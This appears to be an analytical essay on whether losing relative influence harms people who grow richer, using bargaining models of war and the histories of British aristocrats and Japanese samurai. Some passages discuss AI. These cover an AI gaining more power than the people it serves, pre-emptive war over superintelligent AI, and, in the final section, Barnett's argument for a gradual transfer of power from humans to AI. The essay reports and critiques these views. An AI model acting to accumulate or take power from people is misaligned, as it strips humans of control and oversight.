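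On this view, how people lose influence matters as much as how much they lose. Equal basic liberties help make people equal citizens, so a country that gave the rich extra votes would wrong everyone else even if it also made them richer. Cass is less strict about wealth, allowing that large differences in income may be compatible with equal status if wealth buys only consumer goods, and not political power or far better education and healthcare. In the contest over the park, a $10,000 spending limit for each side would restore the residents' even chance without taking anything else from the developer.

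### Limiting wealth to protect influence

John Rawls and many other philosophers have suggested reducing economic inequality to keep the rich from buying political power. In *Equal Political Liberties*, Freiman grants that influence is positional and that, other things being equal, people win elections by outspending their rivals. He objects that people need a motive as well as the means to capture the political process, and that redistribution may strengthen the motive.

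Suppose the government taxes a wealthy man $1 million a year. He would lose money by paying lobbyists $1.5 million to win him an exemption. If the tax doubles to $2 million, the same exemption saves him $500,000 after he pays the lobbyists. Freiman compares this with a bar where customers tip the bartender in return for free drinks. Nobody would tip $7 to avoid paying for a $5 drink, but if the owner tries to stop the practice by raising the price to $10, a $7 tip saves the customer $3.

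A carbon tax discourages pollution because polluters pay it. Freiman says a tax on high incomes is different because it falls on rich people who stay out of politics as well as those who buy influence. It also makes earning more money less attractive compared with lobbying, so some people may put their effort into politics instead. Equalising incomes completely would leave nobody with extra money to spend on influence, but he argues that the rich would use their influence to weaken such a plan before it succeeded.

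Freiman's argument doesn't show that redistribution fails. A tax that removes most of a large fortune also removes much of the money available for lobbying, and he says only social science can settle which effect is larger. His argument is also consistent with people losing influence as their share of wealth falls. If he is right, protecting ordinary people's influence is harder than it looks, and limiting campaign spending directly might be better. He mentions campaign finance reform as one alternative but doesn't assess it.

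### Whose preferences affect American policy

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this kind of influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to national policy. For each question they estimated support for the change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

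On its own, support among middle-income people predicted which changes happened. But when Gilens and Page put middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into the same statistical model, the affluent and interest groups still had a substantial effect and middle-income people had almost none. As support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the estimated chance of a change rose from about 18 to 45 per cent. The study's affluent group represents people at the 90th percentile of income, who are more often well-off professionals than tycoons, so we can't infer from this result how much influence the very rich have.

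The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way on about 98 (53 per cent) and the middle class on about 87 (47 per cent), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The poor did worse than either. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the statistical model tends to underestimate middle-income people's influence because their views are so close to those of the affluent.

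Gilens and Page knew about the agreement and drew a different conclusion from it. They held that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because affluent people want them too, and would get them even if they had no influence. Counting how often each group wins therefore can't distinguish citizens who have no influence from citizens who decide the outcome. Cases where the groups disagree can help, but there were relatively few of them, and some involved questions that mattered far more to one side than to the other.

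Average incomes in the United States grew between 1981 and 2002, the period Gilens and Page studied, so their study is a partial test of whether people can have little say and still do well. If Gilens and Page are right, middle-income Americans got richer and usually got the policies they favoured despite having very little influence of their own, though critics think this group kept a real say. Neither interpretation shows that losing relative influence harmed middle-income Americans, and the study didn't measure whether their share of influence was falling. Their agreement with richer Americans on policy may also depend on the two groups living similar lives. People who use the same roads, hospitals and currency have reasons to want many of the same policies, and those reasons would be weaker if one group were thousands of times richer than the other.

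### Power as the ability to reach one's own goals

All these arguments treat influence as a share of something. Power can also mean the ability to bring about what one wants, and by that definition everyone's power can grow at once. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes such a measure as part of a goal for AI systems. The systems would try to increase people's power without needing to know what each person wants.

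Their measure starts with a list of all the goals a person might have. For each goal, it takes the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, reduced somewhat if achieving it would take a long time. It then squares these probabilities, adds them together and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of eight goals she chooses has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring favours reliable options. If she had only a 50 per cent chance of achieving each goal, the sum would be 8 × 0.25 = 2, and she would have 1 bit.

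Heitzig and Potham combine people's power scores in a way that gives extra weight to those with little power. If *I* is a person's power in bits, the total for a group is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ*I*) over its members, where a larger ξ gives more protection to the weakest. For example, suppose ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each. If one of them drops to 0 bits, no increase in the other three's power can restore the total.

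This protection applies to people who have little power, but not to people who only have less than others. Suppose two people can each be sure of eight goals. Then one gets 800 options and the other 8 million. With ξ set to 1, the group's total rises from 2 bits to about 9.6, although the first person now has one ten-thousandth as many options as the second. The measure is averse to inequality, but it counts any change in which everybody gains as an improvement.

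The probability of achieving a goal also depends on what other people do, so a rival's growing strength can reduce it. Suppose a resident could be sure of achieving any of eight private goals, such as learning the piano, and had a 50 per cent chance of saving the park. Ignoring delays, the sum of the squared probabilities is 8 + 0.25, which gives about 3.04 bits. After growth she can achieve 80 private goals, but her chance of saving the park is 1 in 101. The sum is now 80 + 0.0001, which gives about 6.32 bits. Her total in bits has more than doubled, even though she now has almost no say over the park.

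Whether she is better off depends on how much the park matters compared with the 72 new private goals, but the measure treats every goal as equally important. This suits a system meant to be neutral between goals, but it lets many small choices outweigh one decision that affects a person's whole life. The result also depends on how the goals are listed. If the list divided control over the park into separate decisions about its trees, paths, opening hours and so on, she would lose more bits by losing the contest. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen set of goals could produce convenient but inaccurate results.

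They also consider an AI system that gains more power for itself than it gives to the people it serves, for example because only the system can understand some of its own research. They call it debatable whether this is a problem if the people are becoming more powerful too. They leave to future research how far one person can affect another's ability to achieve goals. That effect matters a great deal for the resident, because her 80 private goals count as certain only if nobody more powerful is likely to take them away.

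## Why a stronger party's promises may not hold

A person's wealth is secure only if the people able to take it have a reason to leave it alone. In a simple bargaining model, a weaker party holds wealth *W*, and a stronger party can try to seize it. The attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs the stronger party *c* whether or not it succeeds, so on average it brings in *pW* − *c*. If the weaker party hands over that amount in advance, the stronger party has nothing to gain by attacking. The weaker party can therefore be certain of keeping at most *W* − (*pW* − *c*).

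Suppose a merchant family has a fortune of 100. A prince could try to seize it at a cost of 20, with a 50 per cent chance of success. An attempt is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to him, so the family can keep 70 by paying him 30. The family's fortune then grows to 1,000, but the prince builds an army that raises his chance of success to 95 per cent. An attempt is now worth 950 − 20 = 930 to him, so the family can still keep only 70.

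| | Wealth | Prince's chance | Worth of an attempt | Family can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50% | 30 | 70 |
| Wealth grows tenfold, power stays the same | 1,000 | 50% | 480 | 520 |
| Wealth grows tenfold, power shifts to the prince | 1,000 | 95% | 930 | 70 |

Growth on its own helps the family, as the rising-tide argument holds. If the prince's chance of success had stayed at 50 per cent, the family could have kept 520. The shift in power cancels that gain exactly, but only because of the numbers in the example. At any chance below 95 per cent, the family would keep more than 70. But if the prince were certain to succeed, the family could keep only 20, which is what an attempt costs him, however rich the family became.

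### When today's bargain won't last

This kind of reasoning comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when both sides could do better by settling. He imagined two countries dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

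The merchant family is in a similar position. If resisting also costs the family 20, it can expect 30 from a fight both at the start (half of 100, less 20) and after the boom (5 per cent of 1,000, less 20). In both cases it could end up with anything from 30 to 70, and a prince who bargains hard might leave it with 30.

Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might fail to settle. Each side may hide or exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so they disagree about who would win. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one side's promise is not credible because that side will later have the power and the motive to break it. A commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when both sides know everything about each other.

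*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why a stronger party's promises may not hold when power is shifting. Suppose two countries share a fishery worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The rising country has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 95 per cent chance from next year on. If the declining country fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80, or 40 a year.

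If the declining country waits, the rising country will be able to get 95 per cent of 80, or 76 a year, by fighting, and won't accept less. That leaves the declining country with at most 24 a year. Even if the rising country gives up the whole catch this year, the declining country would receive 196 over five years by waiting and 200 by fighting now. Over ten years the figures are 316 and 400. A permanent equal split would give each country 50 a year, which is better for both than war today, but the rising country can't bind itself to accept 50 when it will soon be able to demand 76.

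A declining state may go to war even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because, as Fearon writes, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to governments racing to build superintelligent AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

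Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the fishery example, if both countries care about the distant future, this happens when the rising country's chance of winning increases by more than 25 percentage points in one year. A slower shift doesn't lead to a fight. If that chance grew from 50 to 95 per cent by one point a year, the declining country would never do better by fighting than by accepting slightly worse terms, yet it would still end up with at most 24 a year. People's failure to resist a gradual loss of influence is therefore weak evidence that the loss does them little harm.

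A concession can itself also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. Workers who trade the power to strike for a generous pension make a similar concession, because they can't strike if the employer later cuts the pension.

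### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson used this logic to explain why rich elites in many Western countries gave the vote to people who would tax them in the nineteenth century. The elites could have kept power and paid the poor not to revolt, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue after the danger of revolution had passed. Extending the vote made the promise of future payments credible because it changed who would decide about taxes.

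Whether payments are enough to prevent a revolution depends on how often the poor can threaten the elite. Suppose a successful revolution would be worth 5 a year to each poor person, and the elite can afford to pay each of them 10 a year. If the poor can revolt only one year in ten, the elite will pay only in those years, so the payments average 1 a year and revolution looks better. If they can revolt six years in ten, the payments average 6, which is better than revolution even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state in the 1880s without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it.

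The British record fits parts of this account. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, though the First World War also pushed them up. The 1832 Act fits less well because it left some 23 million people without a vote, and in the basic model, extending the vote doesn't commit the elite to anything if the poor remain a minority of voters. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to account for gradual reforms.

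Historians have other explanations for why more people got the vote. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform to improve its own position. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably played a part, especially in extending the vote to women, but argue that in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men got it.

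If they are right, a payment and a vote worth the same amount today have different effects, because the payment adds to *W*, the amount there is to take, while the vote lowers *p*, the chance that someone can take it. In the example of the prince, giving the family another 900 did not make it more secure, because his chance of success rose at the same time.

Money can sometimes buy influence back. If the family could spend 450 of its 1,000 on guards and allies who brought the prince's chance back down to 50 per cent, it could keep 295 of the remaining 550, which is far more than 70. But this works only if the protection is for sale and the prince doesn't respond by spending more himself. People whose income comes from the stronger party are in a worse position, because it can stop paying them when they begin to hire guards.

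Formal influence can also fail. Acemoglu and Robinson later distinguished power that the law grants from power that people hold in practice. After the American Civil War, slavery ended in the South and formerly enslaved men gained the vote, which protected them only as long as they could use it. Landowners still kept a system of low-paid plantation labour through intimidation, violence and laws that made it hard for workers to leave.

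### What seizure costs the stronger party

In the example, the prince loses only the cost of the attempt. In practice, seizing the family's fortune might also frighten away other merchants, raise the interest rate on his debts and weaken the courts that protect his own property. Let *D* be this further damage to him, and assume that any attempt causes it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. An attempt is then worth *pW* − *c* − *D* to him, so each unit of *D* lets the family keep one more unit of its wealth.

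To protect the whole 1,000, *D* must be at least 950 − 20 = 930. If *D* is only 500, the family can keep 570. The damage must also grow with the fortune, so a family with 2,000 would need a *D* of 1,880 to be completely safe. This damage is the best reply to the security argument, because modern economies depend heavily on trade and credit, and a government that confiscates property may lose far more than it takes. But the reply works only if *D* stays large when the balance of power changes.

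Repeated dealing is one source of *D*. Suppose the prince collects 46.5 a year in customs duties from the family's trade, and that the trade would stop if he seized its fortune. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that income is worth 930 to him today, just enough to protect the family. If he is less patient and discounts the future at 10 per cent, it would take duties of 93 a year to protect them. If another merchant can take over the trade, he loses no duties when the family leaves, and this part of *D* falls to zero.

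For repeated dealings to enforce a promise, the weaker party must also survive to retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather shoot the other in the back than live in peace, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. However long they expect to live near each other, neither can rely on the threat of future punishment, because he would be dead and unable to carry it out. A family that loses everything may be in much the same position, unless other families punish the prince on its behalf.

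An effective sheriff would solve the gunslingers' problem. Powell compares such enforcement to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the expense of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. A court with the power to make the prince pay a fine of 930 would make the family safe. Weak countries often have no such court when they sign treaties with strong ones, as the Cherokee Nation found with the United States.

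Divisions among the powerful can help too. Judges may refuse to enforce a confiscation, and a rival prince may offer the family refuge. But in Powell's model of a divided country, a ruling faction may start a war that the country as a whole would be better off avoiding, because winning helps the faction stay in office.

*D* protects people only when whoever makes the decision bears the damage. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The stronger country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so as a whole it would do better to accept anything above 64, and its opponent would concede up to 84. But the stronger country's ruling faction receives 80 per cent of whatever the country holds if the faction is in office, and only 20 per cent if it is not. If victory raises the faction's chance of staying in power from 50 to 90 per cent, it will refuse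 any offer below about 95, which is more than the opponent would concede, and the countries will fight. A politician might similarly seize a minority's property to win an election, even if the seizure makes the country poorer.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) illustrates why timing also matters with a model of an elite that ordinary people can't realistically overthrow. Suppose one person in ten belongs to the elite. Each person can produce 100 in the open economy, where the elite can tax all of it, or 60 informally, where ordinary people can hide half of their output.

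If the two groups could make a binding agreement and split the gains equally, each ordinary person would produce 100 and keep 50, and each member of the elite would receive 550. Without a binding agreement, ordinary people expect the elite to take everything they produce in the open economy, so they work informally and each keep 30. Each member of the elite receives 370, and total output is 36 per cent lower. This loss doesn't restrain the elite, because it has already happened by the time the elite sets the tax. In this model, people's fear of seizure causes the damage, and only a credible commitment could prevent it.

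Fearon mentions another solution, which is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. Extending the vote is a domestic version of this. The stronger party has to act while the weaker one can still make trouble, because the stronger party has much less reason to give up power afterwards.

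### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the stronger party cares only about its own gain and judges the odds correctly. But many people who could take from others don't consider it. Parents rarely empty their children's savings accounts, and many officials would refuse to carry out an illegal confiscation even if nobody would punish them. Affection and norms like these can make a weaker party much safer than the model predicts. But they may change once the two groups have less to do with each other, and the model can't predict whether they will.

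Ideology can protect a rich minority or endanger it. A government committed to property rights may leave the minority's wealth alone even when seizing it would be profitable, while a government that regards the minority as an enemy may ruin it even at a loss to itself.

Mistakes about the chance of success mostly make an attack more likely. If the family with 100 pays the prince 30, but he wrongly thinks his chance of success is 80 per cent, he expects to get 60 by attacking, so he attacks anyway. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own country's chances at about even. They couldn't both have been right, and Russia's confidence led it to refuse compromises that might have prevented the war.

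Even without mistakes of this kind, the model can't predict when a particular promise will fail. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The same is probably true of seizures of property. Under the same conditions, one rich but powerless group might keep its property for a century while another loses everything in a year.

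## What happened to British aristocrats and Japanese samurai when they lost power

Matthew Barnett's main example in a January 2025 comment is the British aristocracy. He argues that aristocrats lost much of their influence through industrialisation but did not necessarily become worse off individually, because one person's gain need not be another's loss, and that most other people gained. David Duvenaud used the same example to make the opposite point in his interview with Wiblin that August. He said that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on a giant new source of wealth. As far as he understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

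Neither Barnett nor Duvenaud gave figures. Since 1858, however, official records in England and Wales have shown what most wealthy people left when they died. These records support Barnett for the decades before the First World War and Duvenaud for several decades after it. Japan's samurai, a hereditary class of warriors, lost their power much faster, and many fared worse.

### Britain's landowners from the 1870s

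In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). Landowners also ran the government. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry, and peers could block bills in the House of Lords. Landowning families used patronage to place their younger sons in the army, the Church of England and the civil service.

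By then Britain had been industrialising for a century. The usual view, given in a Macmillan history textbook and close to Barnett's, is that individual aristocrats suffered little materially because a growing urban population needed the food from their land. Some did very well because they owned coal or the land under expanding cities. Duvenaud's picture of a class that missed out on the new wealth is therefore too simple.

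The first serious blow to British aristocrats came in the late 1870s, when railways reached the North American prairies and cheap wheat arrived in Britain just as farmers were suffering bad harvests and cattle disease. Some landowners' farm incomes fell by as much as half over the next fifteen or twenty years, though the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford, who had large urban estates, lost relatively little. Taylor's *Peers, Buccaneers and Downton Abbey* finds that as farm prices fell, aristocrats married fewer women from landed families and more American heiresses with large dowries. Cannadine's figures suggest that such marriages rescued few of them, because only about a tenth of aristocrats' brides between 1870 and 1914 were American and most of those were not especially rich.

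The aristocrats then lost political power. A Liberal government introduced a new death duty in 1894, with a top rate of 8 per cent on estates worth more than £1 million. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a supertax and new land taxes to pay for old-age pensions and warships. The House of Lords rejected his budget, although by convention it left taxation to the Commons. The Liberals stayed in office through two general elections in 1910, and the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the Liberals' opponents in the Lords. The Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act of 1911, which ended their power to stop tax bills and let them only delay most others, for about two years.

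The threat worked because a vote in the Lords, like any other vote, is a positional good. Existing peers would have kept their seats, but with several hundred new peers voting, each of their votes would have counted for much less.

Between the world wars, barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families. Parliament had raised the top rate of death duty to 20 per cent by the First World War, and it raised the rate to 40 per cent just afterwards and to 80 per cent by 1950. Many families sold land. Historians have often repeated an estimate that a quarter of England changed hands between 1917 and 1921, much of it going to the farmers who rented it, but the evidence for that figure is patchy. The historian John Beckett reported that in 1980 half of the large landowners still had all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier. Landowners in Ireland fared worse, losing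 their property as well as their offices.

### How much poorer the peers became

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tests the familiar story of decline using every available probate record for hereditary peers. These records give the value of a person's estate at death. Peers' average wealth did not fall during the farm depression of the late nineteenth century, either in absolute terms or relative to the economy, even though farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value. Many peers had probably moved some of their money into shares and other investments by then. *The British aristocracy*, an article by the same researchers in The Conversation, gives the averages in today's money.

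| Period | Average recorded wealth of a peer at death |
|---|---|
| First decades of the twentieth century | More than £20 million |
| After the Second World War | About £5 million |
| Decade after the 2008 financial crisis | Nearly £15 million |

A peer who died around 1950 therefore left, on average, about a quarter of what his grandfather had left. Duvenaud's phrase "a little bit poorer" understates that fall but fairly describes the difference between the early peak and recent years. Recent peers have been about as rich in real terms as Victorian peers were, but less rich relative to everyone else. Britain's output per head has grown roughly fivefold since 1900, so the average peer would now need about £100 million to hold the position his predecessor held then.

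The date of the decline depends on whether one groups peers by when they died or when they inherited. Estates shrank most for peers who died during and after the Second World War, but many of these men had inherited in the 1920s, just after Parliament doubled the top rate of death duty. Among peers who inherited from 1920 onwards, the average estate fell suddenly by nearly £10 million in today's money.

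The probate figures understate aristocratic wealth at both ends of the period. They exclude land held in family trusts, which made up most of the property of many Edwardian aristocrats, and they miss money hidden from the tax authorities. Cummins (2022), in *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, estimates that elites conceal around 35 per cent of their inheritance. If recent peers hid that much, a recorded £15 million would mean about £23 million, which is more than the recorded average at the early peak. It is therefore uncertain whether today's peers are richer or poorer than their great-grandfathers, but they have remained rich, and on average they stayed in the top 1 per cent throughout the twentieth century.

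The loss of aristocratic privileges can't be the only reason peers lost wealth, because industrialists who had never had a seat in the Lords lost wealth too. *Where Is the Middle Class?*, a study of every adult death in England between 1892 and 1992, found that the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth fell from 73 to 20 per cent. Peers broadly followed this trend.

But industrialists and peers both had to pay taxes that a much larger electorate had voted for. The landowners who filled the Parliament of 1880 would hardly have passed an 80 per cent death duty on themselves, though the cost of two world wars might eventually have forced them to accept a good part of it. From 1880 to 1914 aristocrats lost influence and kept their money, as Barnett describes. Their wealth fell sharply only after they had lost the power to block taxes, and for many of them the loss came a generation later. This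 timing matters for Barnett's argument because someone who had checked on the peers in 1914 would have concluded that losing influence had done them no harm.

### Families the averages leave out

An eldest son inherited the title and the estate, so probate records for peers leave out most of their brothers and sisters. Younger sons had relied on jobs they got through family influence, and those jobs became harder to get. The Home Office stopped filling posts through patronage in 1908, and the Treasury stopped in 1911. Some younger sons became ordinary professionals, while others went to Canada or Australia on allowances their families paid to keep them away. The probate records therefore cover the family members who were least likely to become poor.

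Even for hereditary peers, researchers found no English or Welsh probate for nearly a quarter of those who died between 1858 and 2018. Some of these estates were settled in Scotland or Ireland, but other peers may have left too little to need probate. Among those with records, the median peer left more than £1 million in today's money in every period, but the poorest tenth left fairly small sums.

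Barnett wrote about aristocrats' well-being, though, and wealth is only part of that. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales rose from the low forties in the 1870s to nearly seventy by 1950. A duke who caught pneumonia in 1880 couldn't get penicillin, but his much poorer grandson could get it free from the National Health Service. Many aristocrats probably gained on balance, but they would have benefited from penicillin even if they had kept their power. The same period also brought the First World War, which killed many of their sons.

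Ordinary families gained little wealth from the aristocracy's decline. Throughout the century to 1992, the median English person died with no significant wealth, and after 1950 only the richest 30 per cent gained from the fall in the elite's share of wealth. Most people gained in other ways, such as through higher wages, better health, pensions and the vote.

### The end of the samurai stipend

Samurai governed Japan until the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when men from a few southwestern domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and formed a new government in the emperor's name. Most of the new leaders were samurai. The class made up 5 or 6 per cent of a population of about 30 million. According to *Taxation and Landownership in the Westernization of Japan* (Ike 1947), it had very little property to fall back on. By the seventeenth century the samurai, who eventually numbered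 about 400,000 households, had left the land for castle towns and lived there on hereditary rice stipends. They filled almost all public posts, and the law barred them from business.

Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes how the new government removed these privileges in stages. In 1869 it ordered the domains to reduce their stipends. In 1872 it allowed samurai to take up farming, trade and industry. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended their monopoly on fighting. The government also began to tax the stipends and offered to buy out the smaller ones for six times their annual value, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8 per cent. About a third of eligible samurai accepted. In 1876 the government banned samurai from wearing swords and made the exchange compulsory for everyone who still had a stipend, this time paying only in bonds.

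The government wanted to save the money it spent on samurai stipends. Basco and Tang (2023) estimate in *The Samurai Bond* that stipends made up between a quarter and a third of all government spending in the 1870s, and according to the history wiki Samurai Archives, they took as much as half of state revenue. The bonds of 1876 were worth 174 million yen. With the earlier buyouts, the total was 210 million yen, nearly half of Japan's national income and six times the government's annual revenue.

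Samurai with large stipends received the worst terms. The table shows what the compulsory exchange meant for three samurai with different stipends.

| Annual stipend | Value of bonds | Interest rate | Annual interest | Share of old income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¥20 | 14 years' stipend, or ¥280 | 7% | ¥19.60 | 98% |
| ¥1,000 | 7.5 years' stipend, or ¥7,500 | 5% | ¥375 | 37.5% |
| ¥100,000 | 5 years' stipend, or ¥500,000 | 5% | ¥25,000 | 25% |

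A poor samurai seems to have lost almost nothing, but most had already taken heavy cuts. For example, Abei Iwane, a samurai official whose domain fought on the losing side in 1868, had a stipend of only 16 *koku* a year by 1873, while his father had received a hereditary stipend of 65. A *koku* was roughly enough rice to feed one person for a year.

Inflation then reduced what the interest could buy. A stipend in rice kept its value when rice became more expensive, but a bond paid a fixed number of yen. The price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880, partly because the government printed money to fight a civil war, so ¥19.60 of interest bought about half as much rice in 1880 as in 1877. Prices fell again in the 1880s, which restored the value of the interest, but samurai who had sold their bonds to buy food during the inflation did not benefit. The average loss is therefore hard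 to estimate, and losses probably varied a lot between families with savings and families without them.

The samurai made their last attempt to resist in the civil war. The compulsory exchange of their stipends set off a wave of riots, and in 1877 Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the Restoration, commanded a rebellion from the domain of Satsuma. The new conscript army, made up largely of commoners, defeated the rebels within the year. The government had found other soldiers three years before it stopped paying the samurai, so they could no longer threaten the state by refusing to fight. The stipends had lasted more than two centuries, but the promise to pay them could not bind the state once it no longer needed the samurai.

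### What became of the former samurai

Many samurai put their bonds into banking. The government allowed new national banks to accept the bonds as capital, and the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. By 1879 former samurai and nobles had contributed 76 per cent of the banks' capital, against about 15 per cent from merchants. However, only 27 per cent of the bonds by value went into national banks. Historians disagree about how well samurai ran their businesses. Basco and Tang find that in regions where samurai held more bonds per head and railways arrived early, incomes from services grew faster and incomes from farming grew more slowly.

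Abei welcomed the end of stipends. In 1874 he wrote an angry letter to the governor of Fukushima, who was preventing local samurai from giving theirs up. Abei thought that living on unearned income weakened samurai and was unfair to the taxpayers who funded it. He expected samurai to regain their pride if they had to work. At the time, only 10 to 20 per cent of samurai in his area were willing to surrender their stipends. Abei was later elected to the national parliament and became vice-president of its lower house in 1893.

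Some samurai families remained prominent decades after their class lost its privileges. *The Last or Lasting Samurai?* (Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues, 2025) uses directories of prominent Japanese people published between 1903 and 1939, which list about 77,000 business leaders, senior officials, scholars and professionals. Samurai families were overrepresented in this group, above all in public service. Education helped them stay in the elite. Before the Meiji Restoration, schooling beyond the elementary level had been almost entirely for samurai, and their children remained more likely than commoners' children to go on to higher education.

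Ichimura and colleagues also measured what happened when a prefecture opened a second secondary school, as many did after 1891. The number of elite public servants from samurai families rose by 79 per cent, and the number of elite business managers from commoner families rose by 24 per cent. Nearly all the increase came from people whose fathers had not belonged to the elite. Some samurai families that had dropped out of the elite could therefore return through the new schools, although only about 2 per cent of the population attended one.

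These results describe people who reached the top, and most of the 400,000 samurai households never appeared in a directory. An official who inspected Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 reported that former samurai there were increasingly hungry and cold. Few of those who had borrowed money to start businesses had succeeded. He blamed their laziness, but his government had just abolished their incomes and might be expected to blame them. A man whom the law had kept out of commerce until he was forty might well have failed however hard he worked.

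### Why the British decline was gentler

| | British landowners | Japanese samurai |
|---|---|---|
| Time over which they lost power | About 1880 to 1950 | 1868 to 1877 |
| Main source of income | Their own land and investments | Payments from the state |
| Compensation | None for lost influence, but they kept their property | Bonds worth 5 to 14 years' income |
| Remaining influence | Seats in the Lords, links to the Conservative Party | Official posts, samurai allies in government |

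British landowners had time to adjust. A family whose rents fell in the 1880s could sell some fields, buy shares and train a son as a lawyer before the heaviest taxes arrived. The samurai had eight years between the Restoration and the date when the government made them exchange their stipends for bonds, and for the first four they could not legally go into business.

Landowners' income also did not depend on a government's willingness to pay it. Parliament could tax an estate, but it needed a majority for every increase, and families found ways to reduce the bill, such as giving land to their heirs early. The Japanese government could end a samurai's income with one decree because it paid him. Bonds gave the samurai property of their own, which brought them closer to the British landowners' position. This protected them, since the government redeemed all of the bonds by 1906, but inflation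 could still reduce the bonds' value, and the government had a large influence on inflation.

Continued influence seems to have helped both groups. Until 1999, most British peers could sit and vote in the House of Lords by right of birth. The New York Review of Books suggests that these seats were the main reason aristocrats gave up power quietly, because they could still believe they had a voice in government decisions. If so, keeping a little influence made it easier for them to lose the rest. In Japan, former samurai ran the ministries and prefectures. The governor who obstructed Abei was one of them, and Sakeda and Akita think he was probably trying to protect samurai from poverty.

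British landowners had more time, more property and more friends in power than the samurai, and they lived in a much richer country. Two cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most. Income alone does seem to be a poor measure of how secure a group is. In 1867 a senior samurai with a generous stipend may have been as comfortable as an English squire, but the samurai could lose everything as soon as the state changed its policy.

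### Gains to everyone else

Barnett also uses the comparison to make a moral argument. People generally don't regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, he argues, because the world contained many other people whose interests counted just as much, and industrial progress mostly benefited them. He thinks the same reasoning could make a gradual, peaceful transfer of power from humans to AI systems a good thing.

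Gains to other people may justify a group's loss, but they don't show that the group escaped harm. Suppose a change takes 1,000 points of welfare from each of 7,500 landowning families and gives one point to each of 30 million other people. The families lose 7.5 million points and everybody else gains 30 million, so someone who simply adds up welfare will approve of the change. The families are still worse off, and they may have a claim to compensation, as Japan's government accepted when it gave the samurai bonds.

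The reasoning applies well to aristocrats partly because much of what they lost was power over other people. A landowner who could no longer choose his district's MP lost a power that his tenants arguably should have had all along. Influence moved from a few thousand families to millions of voters, and the aristocrats' children were more equal to everyone else.

The British aristocracy lost influence to a larger group of people, but if the whole population loses influence, there may be no larger group of humans to receive it. If it passes to the few people who own the machines, the change reverses what happened in Britain, and the comparison with the aristocracy counts against it. People might accept the change because everyone becomes richer, but that argument relies on their own absolute gains, so a comparison with tenants or factory workers is unnecessary.

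Barnett's version can still hold despite this objection if AI systems have interests that matter morally. He thinks they may, and he compares them to children, whom most parents want to grow up and pursue their own goals. On that view, humans would be in the aristocracy's position and AI systems in everyone else's. The argument would then depend on whether AI systems have experiences or preferences that count morally and whether their lives would go well, because their gain is supposed to outweigh people's loss.

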